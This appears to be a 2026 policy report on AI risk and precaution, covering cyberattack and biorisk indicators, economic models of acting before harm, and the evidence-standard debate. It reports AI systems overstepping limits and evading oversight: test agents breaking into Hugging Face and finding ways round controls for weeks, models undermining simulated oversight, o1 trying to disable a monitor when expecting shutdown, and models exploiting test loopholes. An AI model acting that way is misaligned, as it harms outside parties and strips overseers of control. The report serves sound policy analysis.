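| Cyberattacks | Models solved nearly all of some older hacking tests, and US officials came to see Mythos as a security risk | Models under test broke into companies, and the yearly count of published software flaws more than doubled |
| Biological weapons | Three developers added safeguards because they lacked proof that their models were below a threshold | No public record of an AI-enabled attack with mass casualties |
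| Loss of control | Models undermined simulated oversight in laboratories, but experts judged that they could not yet cause a lasting loss of control | Agents got round real controls for weeks, and people then stopped them |

The record of 2026 supported capability tests most in cybersecurity. The number of software flaws published that year passed 100,000 in November (Abdullahi (2026), *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen (2026), *100.000 CVEs*). Cornelißen quotes a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who says AI-assisted searching drives most of what the company sees.

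More published flaws do not necessarily mean more harm, since owners can fix the flaws that friendly researchers find. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, much the same share as before. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's July estimate that the share was about 1% for flaws discovered by AI. Microsoft's monthly update for October covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them.

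If attackers exploited 1.4% of flaws in both years, however, the number exploited still rose from about 670 to 1,400, because the total grew. Other counts, which define exploitation differently, show smaller increases. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the US government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks grew 37% faster than a year earlier, while published flaws rose 105%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, a yearly pace of about 212, which is two-thirds more than the 127 it counted in all of 2025.

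Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers who quickly exploit serious flaws that are already public, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. They think attackers may be using AI to identify a flaw by comparing the software before and after it was repaired. Officials who expected better models to bring more hacking were therefore right, but attacks probably did not increase as fast as discoveries of flaws. These counts do not measure damage, because one exploited flaw may affect a single company or thousands.

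In biology, nothing has happened that could confirm or refute the warnings. By December, Claude Opus 4 had been in use for about a year and a half, which is far too short to distinguish between the Forecasting Research Institute's yearly risks of 0.3% and 1.5%.

The one disputed mass-casualty case is the February strike on a school in Iran, where the role of an AI-enabled targeting system is still unclear. None of the developers' thresholds discussed above covered military targeting, so even if AI's role were confirmed, the strike would not be evidence that those tests had given useful warning.

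Whether the 2026 incidents involved loss of control depends on the definition. In February, Bengio and colleagues reserved the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and judged that current systems could not cause such a loss. The summer's incidents did not contradict that judgement, since OpenAI regained control by stopping its tests and rebuilding some of its systems. The UN panel's broader definition requires only that people be unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. OpenAI's agents arguably met that definition in July, when they kept finding new ways round the controls after staff had repaired the service.

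Some of the reasons for the February judgement had nevertheless weakened. Bengio and colleagues had noted that agents lost track of long tasks, but Anthropic's models kept up their attacks for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI's agents kept going for days by sharing what they learned, so the length of task a single agent could finish understated what a group could do. Other limits remained. Mythos 5 failed to get money for a phone number, though it found a way to proceed without one.

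The summer also exposed a gap in the indicators. Hacking tests had shown that models could break into computers, but not when they would do so without permission. Anthropic's pre-release behaviour checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. The intrusions occurred during tests, partly because developers had removed the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Testing is usually among the cheapest precautions, but it now carries a risk of causing harm.

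### Hindsight

After an event, people tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war in the early nineteenth century. Those who were told a particular outcome judged it more likely than those who were not told, even when asked to answer as though they had not known it. Anyone who reads the February evidence after the summer of 2026 can easily make the same mistake. The laboratory studies of models that evaded oversight now look like clear warnings, and it is easy to forget how artificial they seemed at the time.

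The breach was not obvious in advance, even to specialists. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack surprised her, although she also called it a major warning shot.

A bad outcome does not prove that an earlier decision was irrational. The household in the smoke-alarm example would have been right to reject the fireproofing even if its house later burned down, because the risk was too small to justify the price. Likewise, an official who opposed a pause on AI training in February could have expected an incident like the Hugging Face breach and still thought it did not justify a pause. The breach was also far less harmful than the catastrophes officials had been arguing about.

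Counting only the warnings that came true would also be misleading. Since 2023, people worried about AI had warned of engineered pandemics, attacks on power grids, runaway self-improvement and much else. With so many predictions, at least one was fairly likely to look good by 2026. A fair score would include those that had not come true, while allowing for the many that had no date.

The incidents should still change what officials expect next. Suppose, using invented figures, that an official in February considered two views equally likely. On the first, there was a 60% chance that an agent under test would break into an outside company that year, and on the second a 15% chance. The breach is four times as probable on the first view, so the official should now give that view 80%. This is a large change of opinion about whether agents will get past their controls, but a catastrophe would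 require much more than an agent doing so.

A fair criticism of earlier inaction must be based on what people could have known or easily found out at the time. The strongest criticism is that no one checked the test records to see whether any models had reached the internet. By February, developers and experts already knew that models exploited loopholes in tests, and a check would have been a small burden compared with a licensing system or a pause. This criticism would have been fair even if the check had found nothing.

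### Whether the incidents moved policy

Several AI policies predate OpenAI's announcement of the breach, which fits poorly with the common account of 2026 that governments ignored test results until something went wrong. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both date from 2025. Trump signed his order on model testing on 2 June 2026, seven weeks before the announcement, after officials became alarmed at what Mythos could do. Agents at OpenAI were already breaking rules by then, but the public did not know. In July, Illinois adopted a law that requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and its legislators must have drafted it without knowing about the breach.

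On 28 July, soon after the breach, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the summer's best-known appeal, an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It appeared a week after OpenAI's announcement and two days before Anthropic's. The employees asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The breach may well have led some of them to sign, but their request was about AI that helps to build better AI, which is a worry about where capabilities are heading.

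The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is better evidence that the incidents mattered. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The June order had offered the government early access to models, whereas the accord dealt with how companies run themselves, which is where the summer's failures had occurred. But the accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and in that time models continued to improve and the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. It is impossible to tell from the order of events how much the incidents, the improved models and the calls for a slower pace each contributed.

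The incidents had a clearer effect on the companies. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI cited the breach and the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model as separate reasons for its new safeguards. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in tests or in this kind of training. The incident persuaded OpenAI to adopt this rule, which uses a measurement of capability to determine which models it covers.

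## Economic models of acting before harm is observed

OpenAI's new monitoring rule costs money every day, though it will prevent serious harm only rarely. The same is true of most safeguards against rare disasters. Economists have ways to work out when such a safeguard is worth its cost without waiting for a disaster.

### The break-even probability

In the smoke-alarm example, a precaution paid for itself when *p* × *L* × *r* was greater than *c*. Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the break-even probability:

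*p*\* = *c* / (*r* × *L*).

An official who uses this formula only needs to know whether the yearly probability of harm is above or below *p*\*.

The table below gives the break-even probability for policies that cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion a year. All the figures are illustrative. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so by that measure a loss of $1 trillion is equivalent to about 100,000 deaths.

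| Loss from the disaster | Share the policy prevents | $1 billion a year | $10 billion a year | $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 20% | 5% | 50% | never pays |
| $1 trillion | 5% | 2% | 20% | never pays |
| $1 trillion | 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| $10 trillion | 20% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

The formula also shows which disagreements matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, the median expert thought that AI able to match top virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. If such an epidemic causes a loss of $1 trillion and a policy prevents a fifth of that loss, the added risk justifies spending up to $2.4 billion a year on the policy. Someone who thinks the added risk is ten times smaller should still accept spending up to $240 million. Under either estimate, a reporting scheme that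 costs $100 million a year is worthwhile and a restriction that costs $100 billion a year is not. The disagreement matters only for policies that cost between $240 million and $2.4 billion a year. Three years without a catastrophe cannot resolve it, because they rule out only rates above about one catastrophe a year.

The share of harm a rule would prevent deserves as much scrutiny as the probability of disaster. A testing rule may prevent almost nothing if it misses the dangerous models or if criminals can avoid it by using a foreign model, and then no plausible probability of disaster would justify it.

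### The value of keeping options open

The break-even formula leaves out the option to wait and learn more, which governments often have. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed why this option matters when one of the choices is permanent, such as building on wilderness. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying such a commitment.

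Suppose a developer wants to publish a model for anyone to download, a step nobody can undo. In this invented example, publication would bring benefits of $2 billion in the first year and a further $10 billion in later years. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case criminals will use it to do $30 billion of harm after the first year. Publishing now is worth 2 + 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $6 billion on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

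Suppose that a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous. If the developer waits and publishes only a safe model, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = $8 billion. Waiting is better, even though it gives up $2 billion. If the developer waited a year and learned nothing, publishing would be worth 10 − 6 = $4 billion. The quasi-option value is the difference, $4 billion.

The advantage of waiting disappears if the developer can withdraw the model after release. Suppose it offers the model only through its own website, and would find any danger within the first year and then withdraw the model. Releasing at once is then worth $2 billion + 0.8 × $10 billion = $10 billion.

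Regulation can also be hard to undo. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of power stations required to install scrubbers, which clean their exhaust gases. The owners cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be less harmful than people feared. That is a reason to wait before regulating, while the chance of permanent damage is a reason to regulate early. An ordinary cost-benefit test leaves out both effects, and Pindyck offers no general rule about which is larger. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that irreversible policy costs often have the larger effect in environmental policy.

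For AI, the balance depends on the policy. A legislature can repeal a duty to report incidents, and a government can use a testing laboratory for other work. A licensing agency is harder to remove, partly because established companies benefit when it keeps out competitors. LawAI proposes "radical optionality", in which governments aggressively adopt measures that improve safety without slowing innovation much, so that they can still make good decisions later. The option argument supports this strategy only for measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse.

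### Deciding before the risk is high enough

Lead time, the time between deciding on a safeguard and having it in operation, moves the decision earlier. A policy should start working when the yearly risk reaches the break-even probability, so a government has to decide while the risk is still lower. If the risk doubles every *d* years and the lead time is *k* years, the government should decide when the risk reaches

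*p*\* / 2^(*k*/*d*).

The $1 billion policy has a break-even probability of 0.5%. If it has a two-year lead time and risk doubles every year, the government should adopt it when the risk is 0.125%. If risk doubles every six months, the government should adopt it at about 0.03%. A government that waited until the risk was 0.5% would have no protection until the risk reached 2% in the first case and 8% in the second. The doubling times are invented, but long lead times are common. The audits that Illinois now requires begin only in 2028, and most of the EU's duties for high-risk systems will start more than three years after it adopted the AI Act.

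A government that doubts the danger can shorten the lead time without adopting the policy. Suppose spending $50 million now on writing standards and training inspectors would let it start the $1 billion-a-year policy 18 months sooner. At a yearly risk of 1%, the policy prevents $2 billion of expected loss a year, for a net gain of $1 billion a year. Starting 18 months sooner is worth $1.5 billion if the government turns out to need the policy, so the preparation is worth the money if the chance of needing the policy is above about 3%.

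### Learning by waiting

In the example of the downloadable model, testers could discover the danger while the public waited. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher similarly assumed information would arrive with time whether or not development went ahead. If people could discover the danger only by using the model, they would learn nothing from a year's delay, and publishing now ($6 billion) would beat publishing later ($4 billion). Much of the economic debate about AI regulation depends on whether information about danger arrives with time or only through use.

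In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about a new technology's risks by waiting. In their model, every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage.

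Let *μ* be the probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and *η* the chance that a sector cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when the gain from using it this year is larger than

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the lasting loss if the sector is stuck).

In their illustration, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%, so the sector has a 0.5% chance of being stuck in a disaster in the first year. As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and more sectors should adopt. But three such years lower *μ* only from 20% to 17.7%, because a disaster that takes 20 years to arrive on average would probably not have happened by then.

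The best path is therefore gradual. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth surprisingly calls for slower adoption because a faster-growing technology does more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay gives up little of the total value when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Companies will adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, where those are impractical, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time.

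These results would weaken or reverse under several conditions. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Faster adoption can also be best if regulation prevents misuse, or if early use teaches people how to use the technology safely. The 40- and 60-year figures come from assumed values, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions.

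In the economic model, slower adoption limits how many sectors get stuck but does not make a disaster less likely. This is a reasonable description of an economy that comes to depend on unreliable AI, but a poor one of a biological attack, which might need only one released AI model and one user.

### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a draft of an article published the following year, makes the opposite assumption. The model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that uses AI.

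Let *b* be the benefit in each period, *d* the damage in each period if AI is harmful, *μ* the probability that it is harmful and *δ* the weight that the government gives to the second period. Suppose the government can withdraw AI after the first period. Adopting it fully is then worth

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The third is the benefit of continuing in the second, which happens only if AI proves harmless. Adoption pays whenever

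*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

(The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its proof leads to a plus.) With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, a government that could not learn should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%, while one that learns from use should adopt it at any chance below 39%. At 30%, for example, the government that learns expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 in the second.

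If adoption is permanent, learning makes an optimistic government more careful. With the same figures, it should adopt AI fully only if the chance of harm is below about 15%. Between 15% and 25%, it should hold some adoption back until it knows more. A mildly pessimistic government should allow limited use to find out whether its fears are justified. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper article, similarly recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

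The case for faster adoption reverses if laboratories can find the harm without public use, or if the first instance of harm is too severe to accept as a lesson. Gans mainly considers harms with precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. A society can learn from experience that chatbots help fraudsters and then respond, but it should not want to learn about engineered pandemics that way.

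By 2026, people were learning about AI through both testing and use. Capability tests and the laboratory trial of novices produced information about biological risk without an attack, which is the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume. Users discovered most of the harms recorded in incident databases. The Hugging Face breach fits neither model well, because OpenAI was testing its agents in private and outsiders were still harmed. Laboratory learning can therefore justify delay only if the laboratory is secure.

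*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator who can either allow an AI system's immediate release or require a limited trial and use the results to decide whether the public gets the system. Taxes alone do not work well in this model, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each believes.

### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. A company learns both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. In each period it decides how far to scale up, and it cannot scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but is more willing to take risks than society is, either because other people bear some of the harm or because the company receives an unusually large share of the gains.

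The regulator uses only what it knows to work out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, then makes that path a ceiling. The company can go more slowly without penalty but cannot go faster, and how soon the regulator raises the ceiling depends on what it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit and prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company may learn in private.

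A ceiling makes sense because the company is less cautious than the regulator. If the company stays below the ceiling, it has probably seen bad news that would have worried the regulator even more, so the regulator should let it slow down. If the company wants to exceed the ceiling, that is only weak evidence of safety. The policy is also credible, because the regulator will not later wish it had chosen a different one.

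An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), shows how a record without disasters can mislead a company. When harms are rare and extreme, each period without a disaster makes the company slightly more optimistic. It may stay just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same belief would stop. A simple tax on development can then fail very badly, whereas a hard limit prevents the worst outcomes.

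The argument for a speed limit fails if companies are more cautious than society, perhaps because they fear lawsuits, or if they can easily reverse what they have done. A policy with the best worst-case outcome may also do worse on average than one designed for likely conditions. The theorem also does not specify how high the limit should be. Setting it well depends on the regulator's information, and a regulator with no testers of its own would have almost none.

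Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim that AI needs a limit yet. In June 2026, they judged that the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They acknowledged that this was hindsight. Their judgment also relied partly on a record that showed little harm, and it came a month before the breach of Hugging Face.

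### How to set a trigger

A conditional rule needs a trigger, and every available indicator makes mistakes. The usual way to choose a trigger is to count its hits and false alarms. Suppose testers could look back at 100 models and knew that 10 of them had been dangerous. (The figures are again invented.)

| Trigger | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| High test score needed | 6 of 10 | 5 of 90 |
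| Lower test score needed | 9 of 10 | 30 of 90 |

Lowering the trigger catches three additional dangerous models and produces 25 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than 25/3, or about eight, times as bad as a false alarm.

The right trigger therefore depends on the response it sets off. Suppose a missed model has a 1% chance of leading to a $1 trillion loss that the response would have prevented. A miss then costs $10 billion on average. If the response is a $20 million filter, a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, so the lower trigger is better. The higher trigger is better for a $5 billion ban, because a miss then costs only twice as much as a false alarm. A government could use both, with filters at the lower score and a ban at the higher one.

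Banking regulators have used a trigger like this for years. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, wanted them to build up extra capital during lending booms, before borrowers began to default. Its 2010 guidance starts with the credit-to-GDP gap, which is lending to households and businesses as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. When the gap is below 2 percentage points, banks need no extra capital. When it is above 10, they need an extra 2.5% of their assets, weighted by risk. In between, the requirement is

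2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8,

so a gap of 6 points leads to 1.25%. Banks usually have a year to comply with an increase, and the committee wanted the lower threshold to give warning at least two or three years before a crisis. Regulators can remove the requirement at once when losses arrive.

The committee chose these thresholds by examining past banking crises, most of which had followed large gaps. In 2014, Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius of the Bank for International Settlements compared possible warning signs. They found that the gap worked best several years before a crisis, while the share of income that borrowers spent on their debts was a better guide shortly before it. Some crises occur without a large gap, as in 2008, when German banks lost heavily on American mortgage investments and lending within Germany had given no warning.

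The economists Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina objected in 2011 that the gap often widens when GDP falls, so regulators who followed it mechanically could demand more capital in a recession. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl of the US Federal Reserve found that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap, mainly because new data changed the estimated trend. The Basel Committee had always allowed regulators to use their judgement, and the Bank of England raised its requirement to 1% in November 2017 although the British gap was negative. This precaution was useful in March 2020, when the Bank cut the requirement to zero so that banks could keep lending during the pandemic, a crisis that no measure of credit had predicted.

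AI regulators could copy the graded response, the notice period and the room for judgement. But they could not derive thresholds in the same way, because there is no list of past AI catastrophes to base them on. A developer can also train a model in ways that change its test scores, whereas a single bank has little influence over a country's credit figures.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

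Insurers have some experience of estimating losses without a past disaster to study. Under a programme Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail each year and asks insurers what it would cost them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed a similar exercise for AI in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (August 2026).

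In the 2026 terrorism scenario, hijackers crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia, and a cyberattack disables a large cloud-computing provider at about the same time. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and the time it takes to restore service. Insurers estimate property damage, disability claims and other losses, and how much of the total the government would have to pay. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. One earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

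The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Suppose an AI version cost $7 million a year and the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster was 0.1%. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year, so the programme would pay for itself if it led to decisions that removed 0.7% of that loss.

The Treasury's exercise mainly estimates *L*, the cost of a given attack, and leaves *p* open. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that insurance specialists estimate probabilities as well. One team would invent scenarios, a separate team would price them, and the two would repeat the process regularly. Adding up probability times loss over all the scenarios would give an expected loss that includes events nobody has seen. An analyst who used only the historical record would in effect give each of those events a probability of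 zero. Carpenter and colleagues call judging future risks only by past ones the Lucretius problem.

One objection is that an AI disaster could be global and set off further disasters, so a scenario about a few buildings in Virginia would not prepare insurers to price it. Carpenter and colleagues reply that a pathogen or a cyberattack does much the same damage whether or not AI helped to cause it, and that experts also thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001. Another objection is that official disaster stories would spread alarm, but Carpenter and colleagues expect them to reduce it, because underwriters would give little weight to implausible stories.

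The first reply is persuasive about losses but not about probabilities, because AI may change how often such attacks occur. The private insurance market offers little help with either. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers as pulling back from AI. Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that insurers may lack the capacity to cover large-scale harm from AI, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

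### When the largest losses decide the answer

All these calculations need probabilities that nobody can measure well. Carpenter and colleagues argue that for AI even the list of possible disasters is incomplete, and that a probability means little if the analyst does not know what else could happen. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2023) notes the "huge uncertainty" about the parameters of that paper's model but praises the attempt, arguing that economists should not abandon important problems for lack of data.

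Extreme losses make the uncertainty worse. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a $1,000 trillion disaster has a 0.01% chance. The expected losses are $10 billion and $100 billion a year, so the less likely disaster accounts for 91% of the total. If its true probability is 0.001%, the total falls from $110 billion to $20 billion. No test or trial can distinguish those two probabilities. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that in some models of climate change the expected loss is infinite, because the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than the damage grows.

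Extreme benefits can distort the answer just as much. If AI would lead to medicines that save a million lives a year, a month's delay would lead to about 83,000 more deaths, a loss of $830 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. Officials will favour restrictions too often if they count improbable disasters but ignore improbable cures, and too rarely if they do the reverse.

Repeating the calculation without the extreme cases is one check. If the largest loss included is $1 trillion, a testing programme that costs $100 million a year and prevents a fifth of the loss is still worth its cost at any yearly risk above 0.05%. A restriction that costs $100 billion a year and prevents the same share is not worth its cost at a yearly risk of 1%. At that risk, the loss would have to be at least $50 trillion to justify the restriction.

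## The dispute over how much evidence a policy needs

The break-even formula gives the probability of harm at which a policy becomes worth its cost, but not how good the evidence for that probability must be before a government acts. Researchers have argued about this since 2024.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They asked researchers to list the ways AI could cause harm, study the marginal risk of each, list the possible policies, and draw up a blueprint that matches policies to conditions. The argument is strongest for policies such as licensing, which immediately impose large burdens and are hard to reverse.

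Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the proposal's four milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them. A public catalogue of AI risks already existed when the article appeared, for example, and forecasts of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative. An official who waited for all four could wait indefinitely. It also matters which policies count as highly committal. A ban on a class of models clearly counts, but most of the rules that American states have since adopted for frontier AI are closer to a duty to publish test results, which hardly counts.

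### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17 authors, and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case for restraint in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal," they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually and remained under human control.

Those who expect to have time to correct mistakes point to the gap between what a technology can do and how people use it. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners rebuilt them around it, and the benefits took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity statistics. Organisations have to be more careful where errors can do serious harm. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at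 most 3.5% of working hours. If harm comes mainly through adoption, governments should be able to see problems while they are small.

Adoption has sped up since. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. But that figure counts any firm that uses AI, however little, so it does not refute the essay.

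A better reply is that slow adoption gives little protection against misuse, because criminals can use a model without first reorganising a workplace around it. Nor does slow adoption protect against accidents during development. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that both benefits and risks arise primarily from deployment, yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone had adopted the main model involved. The episode partly supports their expectation that a system that behaved badly would fail its early tests and its developer would shut it down. OpenAI did shut its agents down, but only after they had entered another company's systems.

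Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the use of catastrophe probabilities in policy. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. Neither exists for AI catastrophes, so the published figures are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is. An asteroid posed this kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question.

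The 200-fold disagreement in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey supports this criticism. But an official who refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to adopt a policy. Rejecting a $100 million testing programme because it would do too little good implies that its expected benefit is below $100 million.

The essay's alternative is to prefer robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions are wrong. This works well for measures that take little money or effort, but less well when every option could backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing models openly would strengthen competition and defence if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend cautiously promoting openness anyway, while preparing to change course. But a change of policy cannot recall models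 that people have already downloaded. Their recommendation therefore depends on judging uncontrollable superintelligence unlikely, though they give no probability.

### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence is not neutral, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and a long run of success can hide a serious fault. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes cannot rule out a 28% chance of disaster on each flight.

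Casper and colleagues add that industries have often demanded more evidence as a way to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 an opponent of climate policy wrote that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a passage from Lofgren's 2024 letter about Senate Bill 1047 and ask readers to guess which is which.

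*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) tells the history in more detail. Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed it. The companies still paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they successfully lobbied to limit the first American warning label on cigarettes, in 1966, to a single line. A 1998 legal settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. In the energy industry, researchers warned the American Petroleum Institute in 1968 about melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's scientists later made projections of global warming that mostly proved accurate, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

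Tobacco is a poor match for catastrophic AI risk because smokers were already dying in numbers that researchers could count. A 1954 study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies hid and denied strong evidence, so the case supports making companies disclose what they know, but it is little help in deciding how to act when nobody knows. Climate change is a closer match, since scientists predicted the damage before they could detect it. But those predictions rested on well-tested physics, and no comparable theory connects an AI model's test scores with a number of deaths.

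AI companies have also been more open than those industries were. Commenters on a draft of the California report pointed out that developers publish safety reports and frameworks, and the best-known warnings of 2025 came from the developers. Bommasani and colleagues agree that AI companies' motives may differ from those industries', but write that it is too early to know whether the companies will do what they say.

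Both papers draw their main warnings from dangers that turned out to be real. Saccharin is a counterexample. In 1977, after the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, American regulators proposed banning it. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the cancers arose through a process specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The proposed ban would have been a mistake, and it would have done much more damage than the label did.

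Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to companies that the article did not list. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they do not make its argument wrong. Later events also suggest that the article was not a delaying tactic. Its first author became a lead writer of the California report, which argued for new disclosure rules less than a year later.

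### Regulation that produces evidence

The two sides come closest to agreeing on the distinction Casper and colleagues draw between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues argue that weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence.

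They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess their risks, monitoring their use after release and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government institute to study AI risks.

One objection is that so much documentation would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies had already promised to do some of the most demanding work. That is a good reply for those companies but a weaker one for small firms. Another objection is that the information would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is convincing as long as legislators are as willing to remove a reporting duty that turns up nothing as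 they are to add stricter rules.

Voluntary documentation also faces the obstacle that McGregor described. A company's written account of a danger can help its opponents in court, so a company can protect itself by not investigating its risks. Casper and colleagues would require every frontier developer to assess and document its risks, and let courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors.

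### From the veto to Senate Bill 53

When Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024, he asked three research leaders to advise California on how to govern AI. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft of the resulting report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

The writers had no AI catastrophe to cite. The main new evidence about severe risks was test results and warnings from developers. In February 2025, OpenAI rated the risk from a new model as medium for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. The same month, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter protection, which it applied to Claude Opus 4 in May. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Laboratory studies had also found signs of deception. In one, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable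 a monitoring system in 5% of cases when led to expect a shutdown. The writers added some of this evidence, which appeared after the draft, to the final version.

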